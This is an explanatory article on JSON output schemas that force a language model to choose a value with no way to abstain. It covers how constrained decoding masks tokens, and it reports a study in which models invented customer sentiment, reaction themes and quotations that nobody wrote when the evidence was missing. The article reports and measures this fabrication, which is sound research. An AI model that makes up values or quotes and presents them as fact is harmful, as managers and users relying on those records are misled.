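# Forced-choice output schemas that leave a language model no way to abstain

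## What a forced-choice output schema is

A forced-choice output schema is a format that requires a language model to answer with one of a fixed set of values, none of which means "no answer". Developers use such formats because a program usually reads the model's answer before any person does, and they have to write that program to handle a known set of possible answers.

Suppose a company uses a language model to process its support tickets. One ticket records that the customer phoned, that the priority is high and that the customer has contacted the company three times before. It has no record of the conversation, only a note that nobody transcribed the call. The model must fill in a form about the ticket with a required field, `customer_sentiment`, that accepts only `positive`, `negative` or `mixed`. Nothing in the ticket shows what the customer felt. The scenario adapts an experiment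 from *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026). The three-value list is a simplification, and Usman's form also required a list of complaints and a verbatim quotation from the customer.

The whole schema for the simplified form fits in a few lines:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "customer_sentiment": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["positive", "negative", "mixed"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["customer_sentiment"],
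  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) is a plain-text format for data that programs exchange. A JSON schema, itself written in JSON, describes what valid data looks like. The outer `type` line makes the output an object, JSON's term for a set of named fields with a value for each. The `properties` section contains the one field the developer has defined, and the inner `type` line makes its value a string (a piece of text). The `enum` line lists every string the field accepts.

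The last two lines override JSON Schema's defaults. As its *object* reference page explains, a valid output may by default omit any listed field and add unlisted ones. The `required` line makes it an error to leave out `customer_sentiment`. The `additionalProperties` line makes it an error to add anything else, such as a `note` field to explain that there is no transcript.

### How a model fills in the form

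A language model produces text in tokens. A token is a short string of characters, often a whole word but sometimes part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the instructions, the ticket and the answer so far. Software picks a token using these next-token probabilities and appends it to the text, then the model repeats the calculation.

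On the ticket form, most of the steps are routine: a brace, the field name, a colon, a quotation mark. The answer depends on what the model writes after that quotation mark. The model might well give a high probability there to the first token of "unknown", but the schema does not allow that word. With a prompted schema, the developer only asks for the format, so the model can still break it by writing an ordinary sentence. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking every token that the format does not permit.

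### Enums, booleans, required fields and tool calls

`customer_sentiment` is an enum field, which means its value must come from a fixed list. A boolean field accepts only `true` or `false`; according to JSON Schema's *boolean* page, even 1 and 0 are invalid. A boolean field is therefore a forced choice unless it also allows an empty value. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, includes an example in which the model extracts data from an email and must fill in a required boolean called `demo_requested`. The email asks for a demonstration, so `true` is correct. If half the email's text were missing, the model would still have to enter `true` or `false`, and a `false` would look the same as one recorded for a customer who plainly did not want a demonstration.

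A required field doesn't have to force a choice, because it can hold `null`, JSON's value for "nothing here", if the schema allows it. The ticket schema doesn't, because `null` is not a string and is not on the list. A small change would allow it, as in JSON Schema's tutorial page *Enumerated Values II*, where a performance rating can be a number from 1 to 5 or `null`. A value such as `null` or `unknown` is an abstention option.

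Whether a schema has an abstention option often depends on defaults the developer may not have considered. In its Structured Outputs guide, OpenAI tells developers to mark every field as required and to imitate an optional field by allowing `null` as well as the ordinary type. This is easy to get wrong, as in the guide's own example, which declares a temperature unit as a string or `null` but lists only F and C under `enum`. The JSON Schema standard requires a value to satisfy both rules, so `null` is invalid, though OpenAI's software may be more lenient. Anthropic's Java helper marks all fields as required and ignores a developer's attempts to make them optional. The software kits described in Google's *Generate structured output (like JSON and enums) using the Gemini API* also treat fields as required unless the developer lists them as optional.

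Another of Google's examples, in *Structured outputs*, correctly lets the model abstain. The model turns a cookie recipe into data, and the schema has an optional field for preparation time. The recipe gives a baking time but no preparation time, and the sample output leaves the field out.

Schemas also govern tool calls, in which the model names a function for a program to run, such as a flight search, and supplies the values the function needs. An earlier version of Anthropic's guide pairs the request "Search for flights to Tokyo", which contains no date, with a flight-search function that requires a departure date. The model can ask the user for a date before making the call, but if it makes the call straight away, it has to put in some date. This is a looser case than the ticket because a date is not a choice from a short list. *Padding to k* (2026) studies another looser case, the list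 field with a minimum length, which can lead a model to pad the list. Like the ticket form, both fields require content whether or not the input supplies any.

### Abstention, refusal and hedge

A person handed the ticket could leave the field blank, or fill it in and add a caveat. It helps to distinguish three such responses.

- **Abstention** is not answering because the evidence or knowledge is insufficient: "There is no transcript, so I can't tell how the customer felt."
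- **Refusal** is not answering because the request seems improper or unsafe: "I won't rate a customer's emotions without their consent."
- A **hedge** is an answer with a stated qualification or degree of confidence: "Probably negative, going by the three earlier contacts."

Research papers on language models define abstention differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models recognise unanswerable questions, excludes refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright, but counts a response with caveats as an abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses a broader definition that includes expressions of uncertainty and refusals over potential harm. A broad definition may do no harm for chat, where a sentence can abstain, refuse, express uncertainty, or do several of these at once. Narrower terms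 are more useful for output schemas, because a field may have room for one of these responses but not the others.

The ticket schema allows none of them. The table lists the responses a careful clerk might try and the rule each one breaks.

| Attempted output | What it would express | Result under the schema |
|---|---|---|
| `{}` | Abstention, by leaving the field out | Invalid: the field is required |
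| `{"customer_sentiment": null}` | Abstention, by an empty value | Invalid: `null` is not a string and not on the list |
| `{"customer_sentiment": "unknown"}` | Abstention, in a word | Invalid: not on the list |
| `{"customer_sentiment": "probably negative"}` | Hedge | Invalid: not on the list |
| `{"customer_sentiment": "negative", "note": "no transcript"}` | Hedge, in a second field | Invalid: no additional fields |
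| `I won't rate this customer's emotions.` | Refusal | Invalid: not a JSON object |
| `{"customer_sentiment": "negative"}` | A negative reading of the customer | Valid |

Choosing `mixed` is also a claim about the customer, because it means that the call contained both satisfaction and complaint. The ticket supports that no better than it supports `negative`. Any of the three values on the ticket form would be a fabrication, meaning a concrete value for something about which the input gives no evidence. The value `other` in many classification forms doesn't give the model a way to abstain either. Google's moderation example sorts spam into phishing, scam, unsolicited promotion and other, so a message under "other" is still classified as spam.

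When an OpenAI model refuses a request on safety grounds, the refusal appears in a separate field outside the developer's schema. Under Anthropic's earlier guide, a safety refusal likewise takes precedence over the format. Neither arrangement is meant for a model that lacks the evidence to answer. OpenAI warns that a model may hallucinate values when the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests instructing it to return empty values or a set sentence instead. That advice works for a free-text field, where "no quote available" is a valid entry, but a forced-choice field such as `customer_sentiment` allows neither an empty string nor a sentence.

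A different design would let the model express some doubt. Anthropic's earlier guide includes a classifier for customer feedback that returns a sentiment and, in a separate field, a confidence number. The model could hedge with a low number, but it would still have to return a sentiment.

### Why developers use such forms

Free text is hard for programs to process. dottxt, a company that makes software for structured output, gives the example of a model that labels the same kind of support ticket "Billing", "billing", "BILLING" or "billing issue". A program that compares strings treats these as four categories, so tickets are misrouted and the dashboard totals are wrong. An enum field with the single spelling `billing` prevents this inconsistency. Anthropic's guide lists similar failures, such as missing fields and inconsistent data types, and an earlier version of the guide mentions a booking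 system that expects the number 2 but receives the word "two".

These are good reasons, but they don't justify leaving out an abstention option. A program can read `unknown` as easily as `negative`. Someone does have to write a rule for handling `unknown`, such as sending the ticket to a member of staff, and leaving out the option postpones deciding how to handle those cases.

An automatic check won't catch the omission either. The label `negative` passes the structural check for the untranscribed call just as it would for a call full of complaints. Droettboom (2023) notes in *Understanding JSON Schema* that a schema describes the structure of data, and that validating a complex format will probably take a second stage that checks meaning.

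Fixed-answer formats are used in several kinds of work. In data extraction, a model pulls names, dates or amounts from documents to fill the fields of a database. In classification, it assigns a text to a category, and in routing, that category determines which team or program handles the case next. Multiple-choice benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, often require one letter out of four or five so that a script can grade the answers. Researchers studying the opinions a model expresses give it questionnaires written for people and require it to choose one of the printed responses.

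Automated rating, in which one model judges the output of another, also uses forced-choice formats. Kirichenko and colleagues used a judge model to decide whether each response in their test was an abstention, and the judge had to output "yes" or "no". It was 88% accurate on a sample that human annotators had labelled. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) prints a prompt for the same task that asks for a single word, "Yes" or "No", with no explanation. Neither format lets the judge answer "I don't know" about a borderline response. A one-line instruction is enough to make a forced-choice format, without JSON or a list of fields.

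### Two questions about the answer

If the model enters `negative` for the untranscribed call, the entry in the company's database will look just like one based on a full transcript. A manager who opens the monthly sentiment chart will see it as one more unhappy customer.

That entry might reflect something about the customer, if high priority and repeated contact go with dissatisfaction. It might instead reflect only which of three words was most probable under the model once "unknown" was unavailable, or how the developer worded the list. People who answer surveys and take exams also face forced choices, and researchers have spent decades working out how to interpret the results.

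The second question is whether the model asserted that the customer was unhappy when it entered `negative`. To assert something is to put it forward as true. Someone who asserts a thing without evidence can be criticized in a way that someone who guesses on request cannot. The model had to choose from a list of three words, and it is unclear whether its choice was an assertion, a guess, or neither.

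## How a decoder removes answers and rescales the rest

Developers have three main ways to restrict a model's answer to a fixed list. They can ask in the prompt for one of the listed values, block every other value while the model generates its answer, or compare the model's probabilities for the listed values without generating an answer.

With a prompted schema, the developer's program has to handle any output that breaks the format. Programs commonly reject that output and run the model again. Repeating this until the model gives a valid answer makes the request a forced choice, because `unknown` can never reach the database.

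In label scoring, the program gives the model the text up to the answer and reads the probability of each listed label as the continuation. It records the label with the highest probability. The model writes nothing, so it cannot abstain, and the recorded label may differ from the answer it would have written.

Constrained decoding lets the model write but changes its next-token probabilities at every step.

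### How the software blocks a token

Software first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every string the schema permits. According to Anthropic's guide, this delays the first request with a new schema, and the company's software then keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours from its last use. Besides enforcing the schema, the software adds an instruction to Claude's prompt that describes the expected format.

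*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a parser that, at each step, takes the grammar and the text so far and returns the set of tokens that may come next. At the start of the ticket form, that set contains little more than an opening brace. The parser then permits only tokens that lead to the field name, the colon and the quotation mark that opens the value. After that quotation mark, it permits only tokens that can begin `positive`, `negative` or `mixed`.

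At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Constrained decoding changes the logits just before the softmax. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines this change as adding 0 to the logit of every permitted token and minus infinity to the logit of every forbidden one. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so forbidden tokens get no probability and the permitted tokens share all of it.

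The software then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). The parser moves forward by one token, and the cycle repeats until the closing brace.

The effect of one such step fits in a short formula. Let *p(y)* be the probability the model gave to token *y* before masking and *q(y)* its probability afterwards:

$$
q(y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(y)}{Z} & \text{if } y \text{ is permitted} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
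\qquad \text{where} \quad Z = \sum_{y \text{ permitted}} p(y)
$$

*Z*, the feasible mass, is the share of probability the model gave to the permitted answers before the software blocked the others. Dividing by *Z* makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again.

The form influences the model before any masking, because the model computes *p(y)* from all the text so far, including the field name. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, changed only the name of one field in a form for maths answers, from `steps` to an instruction to solve the problem step by step. On GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 81% to 89%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. Renaming `customer_sentiment` to `complaint_tone` might likewise change the probabilities of the same three labels.

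### Two tickets with the same output

Suppose the model fills in the form for two tickets: the one with no transcript, and another with a short, ambiguous summary of the call. The probabilities in the table are invented, and for simplicity each label counts as a single token.

| Next token | No transcript, before masking | Call summary, before masking | Either ticket, after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
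| `positive` | 0.02 | 0.20 | 33% |
| `negative` | 0.03 | 0.30 | 50% |
| `mixed` | 0.01 | 0.10 | 17% |
| All other tokens | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0% |
| Feasible mass *Z* | 0.06 | 0.60 | |

The decoder multiplies each permitted probability by about 17 for the ticket with no transcript and by about 1.7 for the ticket with a summary. The final percentages are identical because the three labels' probabilities were in the ratio 2:3:1 on both tickets, and dividing by *Z* preserves ratios.

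The database entry therefore doesn't show which state the model was in. Greedy decoding records `negative` for both tickets. Sampling records `negative` half the time for both, so even a thousand runs would not distinguish them. The company also can't treat the 50% as the model's confidence that the customer was unhappy, because the model gave that label a probability of only 3% on the ticket with no transcript. The developer would have to store *Z*, or the original probabilities, next to the label to see the difference.

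There is a mathematical defence of this procedure. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$
\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}
$$

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that masking yields the distribution over the permitted labels with the smallest KL divergence from the model's own. After masking, *q(y)/p(y)* equals 1/*Z* for every permitted label, so the divergence is −ln *Z*. That is 2.81 for the ticket with no transcript and 0.51 for the ticket with a summary. If the model had given all its probability to the three labels, *Z* would be 1 and the divergence would be 0.

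To see why no other permitted distribution is closer, take any distribution *r* over the three labels. Its distance from *p* is

$$
\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, q) - \ln Z
$$

The term KL(*r* ‖ *q*) is never negative, and it is zero only when *r* and *q* are the same. For the ticket with no transcript, a decoder that gave each of the three labels a probability of one third would be 2.91 from the original distribution, slightly further than masking.

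Masking therefore preserves as much of the model's distribution as the schema allows, including the relative probabilities of the three labels. But the closest permitted distribution can still be far from the model's own. Every permitted distribution gives "unknown" a probability of zero, so on the ticket with no transcript, none of them resembles the model's own.

### What the blocked probability contains

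Some of the blocked 0.94 may belong to "unknown" or "not recorded", but some may belong to "Negative" with a capital N, to the same word with a space in front of it, or to near-synonyms such as "frustrated". The parser blocks all of these, though several express a definite view of the customer, so the 0.94 doesn't measure how strongly the model favoured abstaining.

Punctuation and field names cause the same problem earlier in the form. Reddy and colleagues observe that feasible mass is often low because the schema demands a particular brace or quotation mark where the model would ordinarily begin a sentence. In one of their examples, a model must solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and enter the result in a form with a single answer field. The feasible mass was near zero for the first few tokens and stayed below 0.53 throughout, even though the model could find the correct answer, 14. Under masking,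 the model entered 27, which is the intermediate result for 2*x* − 1.

Researchers can correct for some differences in how a permitted answer is written. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured the blocked mass for models choosing from a list of tools, and counted a tool's name as permitted with or without a leading space. Even with such corrections, the blocked mass still includes synonyms and differences in phrasing. In Lee's experiment, it predicted the loss on an item only when it was above about 0.48.

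A high feasible mass doesn't prove that the ticket supports any of the permitted labels either. The prompt usually names those labels, and a model trained to follow instructions may give them nearly all the probability regardless of the evidence. The second ticket in the table could have a *Z* of 0.60 just because its prompt described the form more clearly.

### Token-by-token masking and whole answers

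Many labels are several tokens long. The parser checks whether a token can begin a permitted label, but not how likely the model is to complete that label. This can reverse the model's ranking of the labels.

Suppose a schema permits only two strings, AB and CD, where each letter is one token. The model assigns probability 0.9 to A as the first token and 0.1 to C. It then assigns probability 0.01 to B after A, and 0.9 to D after C.

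| Permitted string | Model's own probability | Share when conditioning on whole answers | Share under token-by-token masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| CD | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

Conditioning on whole answers takes the model's probabilities for complete strings, discards the strings the schema forbids and rescales the rest. Suppose the schema permits only AB and CD. The model is ten times as likely to write CD as AB, so CD gets 91%. Token-by-token masking blocks nothing at the first step, since A and C can both begin a permitted string, so the model starts with A in nine runs out of ten. The decoder then raises the probability of B, the only permitted continuation, from 0.01 to 1.

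An enum field can turn an abstention into an answer when a permitted label begins with the same token. Suppose the list contains `satisfied` and `not satisfied`, and the model gives a high probability to "not recorded". The parser allows the token "not" because it can begin `not satisfied`, but then blocks "recorded", so the model has to finish `not satisfied`. Most of the probability of an abstention has then gone to the claim that the customer was unhappy.

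In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), Park, Wang and colleagues brought this distortion to wide attention and named its correction. They asked the model Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without constraints, about 90% of its strings ended in 1. When they imposed a grammar that permits only 00000 and five-digit strings beginning with 1, the share fell to 30%. Mixtral gave 0 and 1 roughly equal probability as the first digit, and after a 0 it could only produce 00000.

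In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) work through a simpler version in which every digit is equally likely. The grammar permits 17 strings, so each should have probability 1/17. But masking gives 00000 probability 1/2, because half of all runs begin with 0.

The correction multiplies each token's probability by a second factor:

$$
q^{*}(y) \;\propto\; p(y) \times c(y)
$$

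Here *c(y)* is the probability that the model, if unconstrained after writing *y*, would complete a permitted answer. Park and colleagues call it expected future grammaticality. In the two-string example, *c*(A) is 0.01 and *c*(C) is 0.9. The corrected weights for the first token are 0.009 and 0.09, which normalize to the 9% and 91% in the table. Ordinary masking in effect sets *c* to 1 for every token that has at least one permitted continuation, however improbable.

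For long outputs, nobody can calculate *c* exactly, because it requires adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. Running the model without a mask and discarding invalid outputs gives the right distribution but can take a very long time. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tried this on test scripts for a database program in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, and only 2 of 500 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B were valid.

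Park and colleagues' algorithm starts with ordinary masking and records the probability it has blocked after each prefix. It lowers its estimates of *c* accordingly, so later samples come closer to the correct distribution. According to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, this can take thousands of samples, and after 100 samples on the database task the results were worse than those of ordinary masking. Their alternative starts from one valid answer, cuts it at a random point and regenerates the rest under the mask. It then keeps or rejects the new version using a rule based on the model's own probabilities. Every intermediate answer is valid, and the process converges on the correct distribution.

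More recent methods move the work to a training stage. Özgü and colleagues train a small separate model to estimate *c* from information the parser already has, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. On average, this reduced the KL divergence from the correct distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of what masking produced, and it took at most 1.25 times as long to run. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself to suit a grammar, which raised performance by an average of 9.8 points over greedy constrained decoding on three tasks. This training changes *p*, which grammar-aligned decoding is designed to preserve.

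For a short enum list, a much simpler solution is to multiply the token probabilities within each complete label, as in careful label scoring, and divide each product by the sum of all the products. If every label is a single token, the problem hardly arises, because the model makes its only real choice in one step.

None of these corrections restores an excluded answer. The model gave the strings AB and CD a combined probability of 0.099, and conditioning on whole answers scales that up to 1, just as masking does. Conditioning corrects how probability is divided among the permitted answers, but both methods discard the other 90%.

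### Free reasoning before a restricted answer

Many models now write their reasoning before they answer, and the mask does not have to cover that reasoning. Anthropic's guide states that the grammar applies to Claude's direct output but not to its "thinking", the reasoning text that comes first.

On the ticket form, the model could therefore write in its reasoning that the ticket has no transcript and that the customer's sentiment is impossible to determine. When the reasoning ends, the mask applies and the model has to enter one of three words. The program reads only the finished form, so the company loses the only record that evidence was missing unless the developer also stores the reasoning.

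Reasoning also changes the probabilities at the field. Suppose the model goes on to reason that the form requires a value and that repeated contact suggests frustration, and settles on `negative`. It may then give `negative` a probability close to 1 at the field. The feasible mass *Z* will also be close to 1, though the ticket contains no more evidence than before, so a developer who stored *Z* to detect unsupported answers would miss this one.

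When a question has an answer, letting the model reason freely first helps considerably. Reddy and colleagues have the model write an unrestricted draft, then keep that draft in the context while it fills in the form. With a draft, the model in the equation example entered 14 with a probability close to 1. On GSM8K, the share of a 1-billion-parameter model's outputs that were both valid and correct rose from 15% to 39%.

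*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) achieves something similar in a single pass by letting the model reason freely until it produces a trigger, and only then applying the mask. When the trigger came too early, accuracy on GSM8K fell by more than 30%, but accuracy on classification tasks barely fell. A sentiment field is a classification task, so a developer might see little benefit from free reasoning in the accuracy figures and leave it out.

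### Whether enforcement harms accuracy on answerable questions

Studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether masking makes models worse at questions they could otherwise answer, partly because their experiments make different comparisons.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models on maths problems, science questions and logic puzzles. Asking for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. The effect was statistically significant in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these it was already present before the decoder masked any tokens. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the format in a second pass significantly improved accuracy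 in 42 of 72 combinations and worsened it in only 2.

Three newer commercial models in the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. Enforcing a format did cause one large failure, when the decoder held GPT-5.4 nano to XML and its accuracy on maths problems fell by 59 points. The model's outputs became much shorter, and instead of solutions it filled answer fields with placeholders, such as a remark that it would proceed to solve the problem.

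*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found larger losses in very small models. Across three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, enforcing a schema with room only for the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. One of the three models improved, because it had been poor at producing JSON without help. Ray also asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn meeting requests into calendar entries. Its output was always valid, with or without enforcement, but enforcement reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as a 180-minute entry for a 30-minute meeting.

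By contrast, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that earlier comparisons were unfair because the constrained and unconstrained models had received different prompts or produced different formats. When they kept prompts and formats the same, masking matched or improved accuracy in their tests, by as much as 17.4%.

For a fixed prompt and a fixed stretch of reasoning, masking provably can't lower the probability of the correct answer if the schema permits it. The answer's probability after masking is its original probability divided by the feasible mass at each of its tokens, and feasible mass is never more than 1.

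This is compatible with the distortion that Park and colleagues describe. If CD is the correct answer in the two-string example, masking raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.10, whereas conditioning on whole answers would raise it to 0.91. Whether masking looks harmful therefore depends on whether a researcher compares it with the unmasked model or with conditioning on whole answers.

Ray's calendar result is consistent with the proof only if something besides the mask differed between the two conditions, or if the mask blocked some way of writing the correct entry. A change in spacing or field order might be enough, since the model would then have to continue from text it was unlikely to produce. The proof also doesn't cover reasoning that the mask restricts. A schema with room only for an answer can leave out the reasoning a small model needs, and Ray advises letting the model reason first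 and applying the constraint late.

For most practical purposes, enforcing a schema seems to do little harm to a capable model that has room to reason and is allowed to give the correct answer. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to constraints on presentation and exclude uses, such as tool calls, in which the constraint also affects what counts as correct. An enum field without an abstention option belongs with the excluded uses. Nguyen and colleagues also note that their guarantee fails if the constraint rules out the correct answer. For the ticket with no transcript, the correct response is that the customer's sentiment is unknown. No permitted string expresses that, so masking reduces the probability of the correct response to zero, however capable the model is.

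## What models write when a required field cannot be answered

When the schema is given in the prompt, a model that receives the untranscribed ticket might fill in the sentiment field, or it might break the format and write that there is no transcript.

Ordinary tests of structured output don't show which of these a model does, because their inputs contain the answers. *LLMStructBench* (2026), for example, pairs each schema with messages that contain all the information the schema requires. Usman designed PhantomFill with inputs that omit the answers.

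### One question in three formats

Besides the untranscribed support tickets, Usman used forty social-media posts on subjects such as health claims, urban policy and parenting. A post came with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The model had to describe how people were reacting, and it answered in one of three formats:

- **Free text.** The model wrote two to four sentences and could explain that it had no replies to go on.
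- **JSON with an abstention option.** Every enum field accepted `insufficient_evidence`, and every text or list field accepted `null`.
- **JSON without one.** The model had to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, list a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quotation.

Both schemas were specified only in the prompt, so a model could break either of them. As a control, Usman also ran versions of the posts with three replies that agreed. A concrete answer was correct for these versions, so they would reveal a model that abstained regardless of the replies.

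A program scored the JSON by checking whether the fields held concrete values. A judge model scored the free text, and a second judge from a different model family agreed with it in 93% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61.

Usman tested nine open-weight models with 0.8 to 26 billion parameters and four commercial models. The table gives the share of trials in which each model fabricated a reaction to the posts. Each figure is based on 40 trials, except for Claude Opus 4.8, which had 53 trials in each JSON format.

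| Model | Free text | JSON with an abstention option | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 changed most. It fabricated in 1 of 40 trials in free text, in none of 40 when the JSON schema had an abstention option, and in all 40 with the stricter schema, which had no such option. In one of those 40, for instance, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given. The two JSON columns give the cleanest comparison because the same program scored both. GPT-5.5 could evidently detect that the evidence was missing, since it used the abstention option whenever it had one.

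Haiku's 0% in the last column has a different explanation. It broke the format in all 40 trials and wrote a paragraph on why it could not fill in the fields honestly. Opus broke the format in 39 of 53 trials and fabricated in seven. These responses are abstentions, because the reason Haiku gave was missing evidence, though Usman calls them refusals. A program that expects JSON treats a paragraph of prose as an error, and a model can write one only with a prompted schema.

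### How much of the fabrication the form explains

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The GPT-5.5 results support this, but most of the others don't. Eight of the nine open-weight models fabricated in at least 82% of free-text trials, where they could abstain. Across all nine, the average rose from 91% in free text to 100% with the stricter schema, so the form can explain only a small part of their fabrication. Sonnet fabricated slightly less often in JSON than in free text. These models mostly failed to recognise or report the missing evidence in any format.

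Usman also writes that all nine open-weight models ignored the abstention option, but it seems to have helped Gemma 4 26B considerably. That model fabricated in 60% of trials with the option, compared with 100% without it and 88% in free text.

The scoring rule is also strict. It counts any definite claim about the crowd's reaction as a fabrication, even though 12,400 likes are some evidence of approval. A model that entered `positive` might have been drawing a weak inference from the likes, but they give no basis for a quotation or for three themes from replies the model never saw.

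Two features of the method make the commercial models' figures less certain. First, Usman ran those models through the companies' command-line tools, which can add hidden instructions to the prompt. Usman argues that such instructions would reduce the measured effect, but a programming tool's instructions might equally make a model more likely to return whatever format the user asks for. Second, no vendor's decoder enforced the schemas, so the figures describe how the models behave when they are able to depart from the requested format.

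Asking for JSON can change a model's answers even when no evidence is missing. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that answers to open prompts such as "Pick a word." became less varied when the prompt asked for JSON without anything enforcing the format.

PhantomFill is a preprint by a single author, Usman. Its synthetic English items cover two kinds of input. Usman has published the scripts that generate the items, along with more than 4,500 model outputs, so other researchers can check the results.

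### Which fields the models invented

The support tickets show where in a form the fabrication occurs. On 20 untranscribed tickets, GPT-5.5 never fabricated in free text or in JSON with an abstention option, and it fabricated every time in JSON without one. An output counts as a fabrication if even one field is invented, and the three fields turned out very differently:

| Required field | Type | Tickets on which GPT-5.5 invented a value |
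|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment | Enum | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation | Free text | 0 of 20 |

For the sentiment, GPT-5.5 typically wrote "frustrated", based on the ticket's high priority and the three earlier contacts. In the quotation field, it wrote "no quote available". The ticket results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard".

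Usman attributes the difference to the fact that a string has room for a disclaimer and an enum field doesn't. Usman groups lists with a minimum length with enum fields, but GPT-5.5 invented complaints to fill one on only 3 of 20 tickets, presumably because an item in a list of strings can also be a disclaimer. It did fill such a list with invented themes on the social-media posts, so having room for a disclaimer doesn't seem to reliably produce an honest answer.

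The sentiment result partly follows from the schema, since any valid output had to contain a sentiment. The only new finding is that GPT-5.5 never broke the format to avoid giving one. The disclaimers are more informative, because the same output could contain both "frustrated" and "no quote available". A company that stored both fields could find many of the invented labels by searching for the disclaimers, but with the one-field ticket form it would have no disclaimers to search for.

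None of the three Claude models fabricated anything on the tickets, in any format. When the schema had no abstention option, Haiku and Sonnet responded to all 20 tickets in prose instead. Opus returned valid JSON with its own fields, a `status` of `insufficient_data` and a `reason`. This also breaks the developer's schema, but a program can read it and pass the ticket to staff. Usman suggests that AI companies should train models to respond this way, so that models can report missing evidence through something like the separate channel that vendors already provide for safety refusals. When the tickets included transcripts, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the Claude models were not simply avoiding the schema.

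Sonnet invented a crowd's reaction in 90% of trials and a customer's in none. Usman offers two possible explanations. Training may have made Sonnet more careful about attributing words to an individual than about describing a crowd, or the missing evidence may have been harder to overlook because the ticket form required a verbatim quotation. Removing the quotation field would help to show which is right. If it is the second, Sonnet might well enter a sentiment without that field.

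Usman also infers that training, not size, determines whether a model abstains or fabricates an answer, because on the posts the smallest and largest Claude models mostly abstained while the middle one fabricated. The comparison is evidence against a simple effect of size, but it can't isolate the effect of training, because the three models belong to different releases (4.5, 4.6 and 4.8) and the pattern disappears on the tickets.

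### Instructions not to guess

Usman added an instruction that told the model not to infer sentiment and to say when it had no reaction data. In free text, this cut fabrication from 39% to 4%, but those figures come from an earlier version of the task and aren't comparable with the main table.

With the stricter schema and the same instruction, four of the six models Usman tried (GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models) still fabricated in every trial. The fabrication rate of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, fell from 100% to 0% because it entered `null` in every field. Opus continued to abstain. Each model had only ten trials, and ten fabrications out of ten are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. The instruction therefore did not solve the problem for those four models, but it may have had a modest benefit.

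The instruction conflicted with the schema, which had no value that would let a model follow it. Phi-4 followed the instruction and broke the schema, while the other four models followed the schema. A company that relies on a prompt to prevent made-up answers could therefore lose that protection when it switches from free text to a JSON form, and the output would not show the loss.

### Fabrication under enforced decoding

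Usman also ran five open-weight models under constrained decoding on the posts without replies. When the schema had no abstention option, they fabricated an answer in 98% to 100% of trials. This was nearly inevitable because the decoder blocked every accurate value for sentiment.

In the version with an abstention option, the decoder permitted `insufficient_evidence` in the enum fields and `null` elsewhere, so the models could have abstained. All five still fabricated in every one of the 200 trials (203 by the count in Usman's text), and none abstained on the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. They used `insufficient_evidence` 12 times in a field for the level of controversy. A typical output of this kind gave the sentiment as positive, listed three themes, quoted a reaction that nobody had written and marked the controversy level as `insufficient_evidence`.

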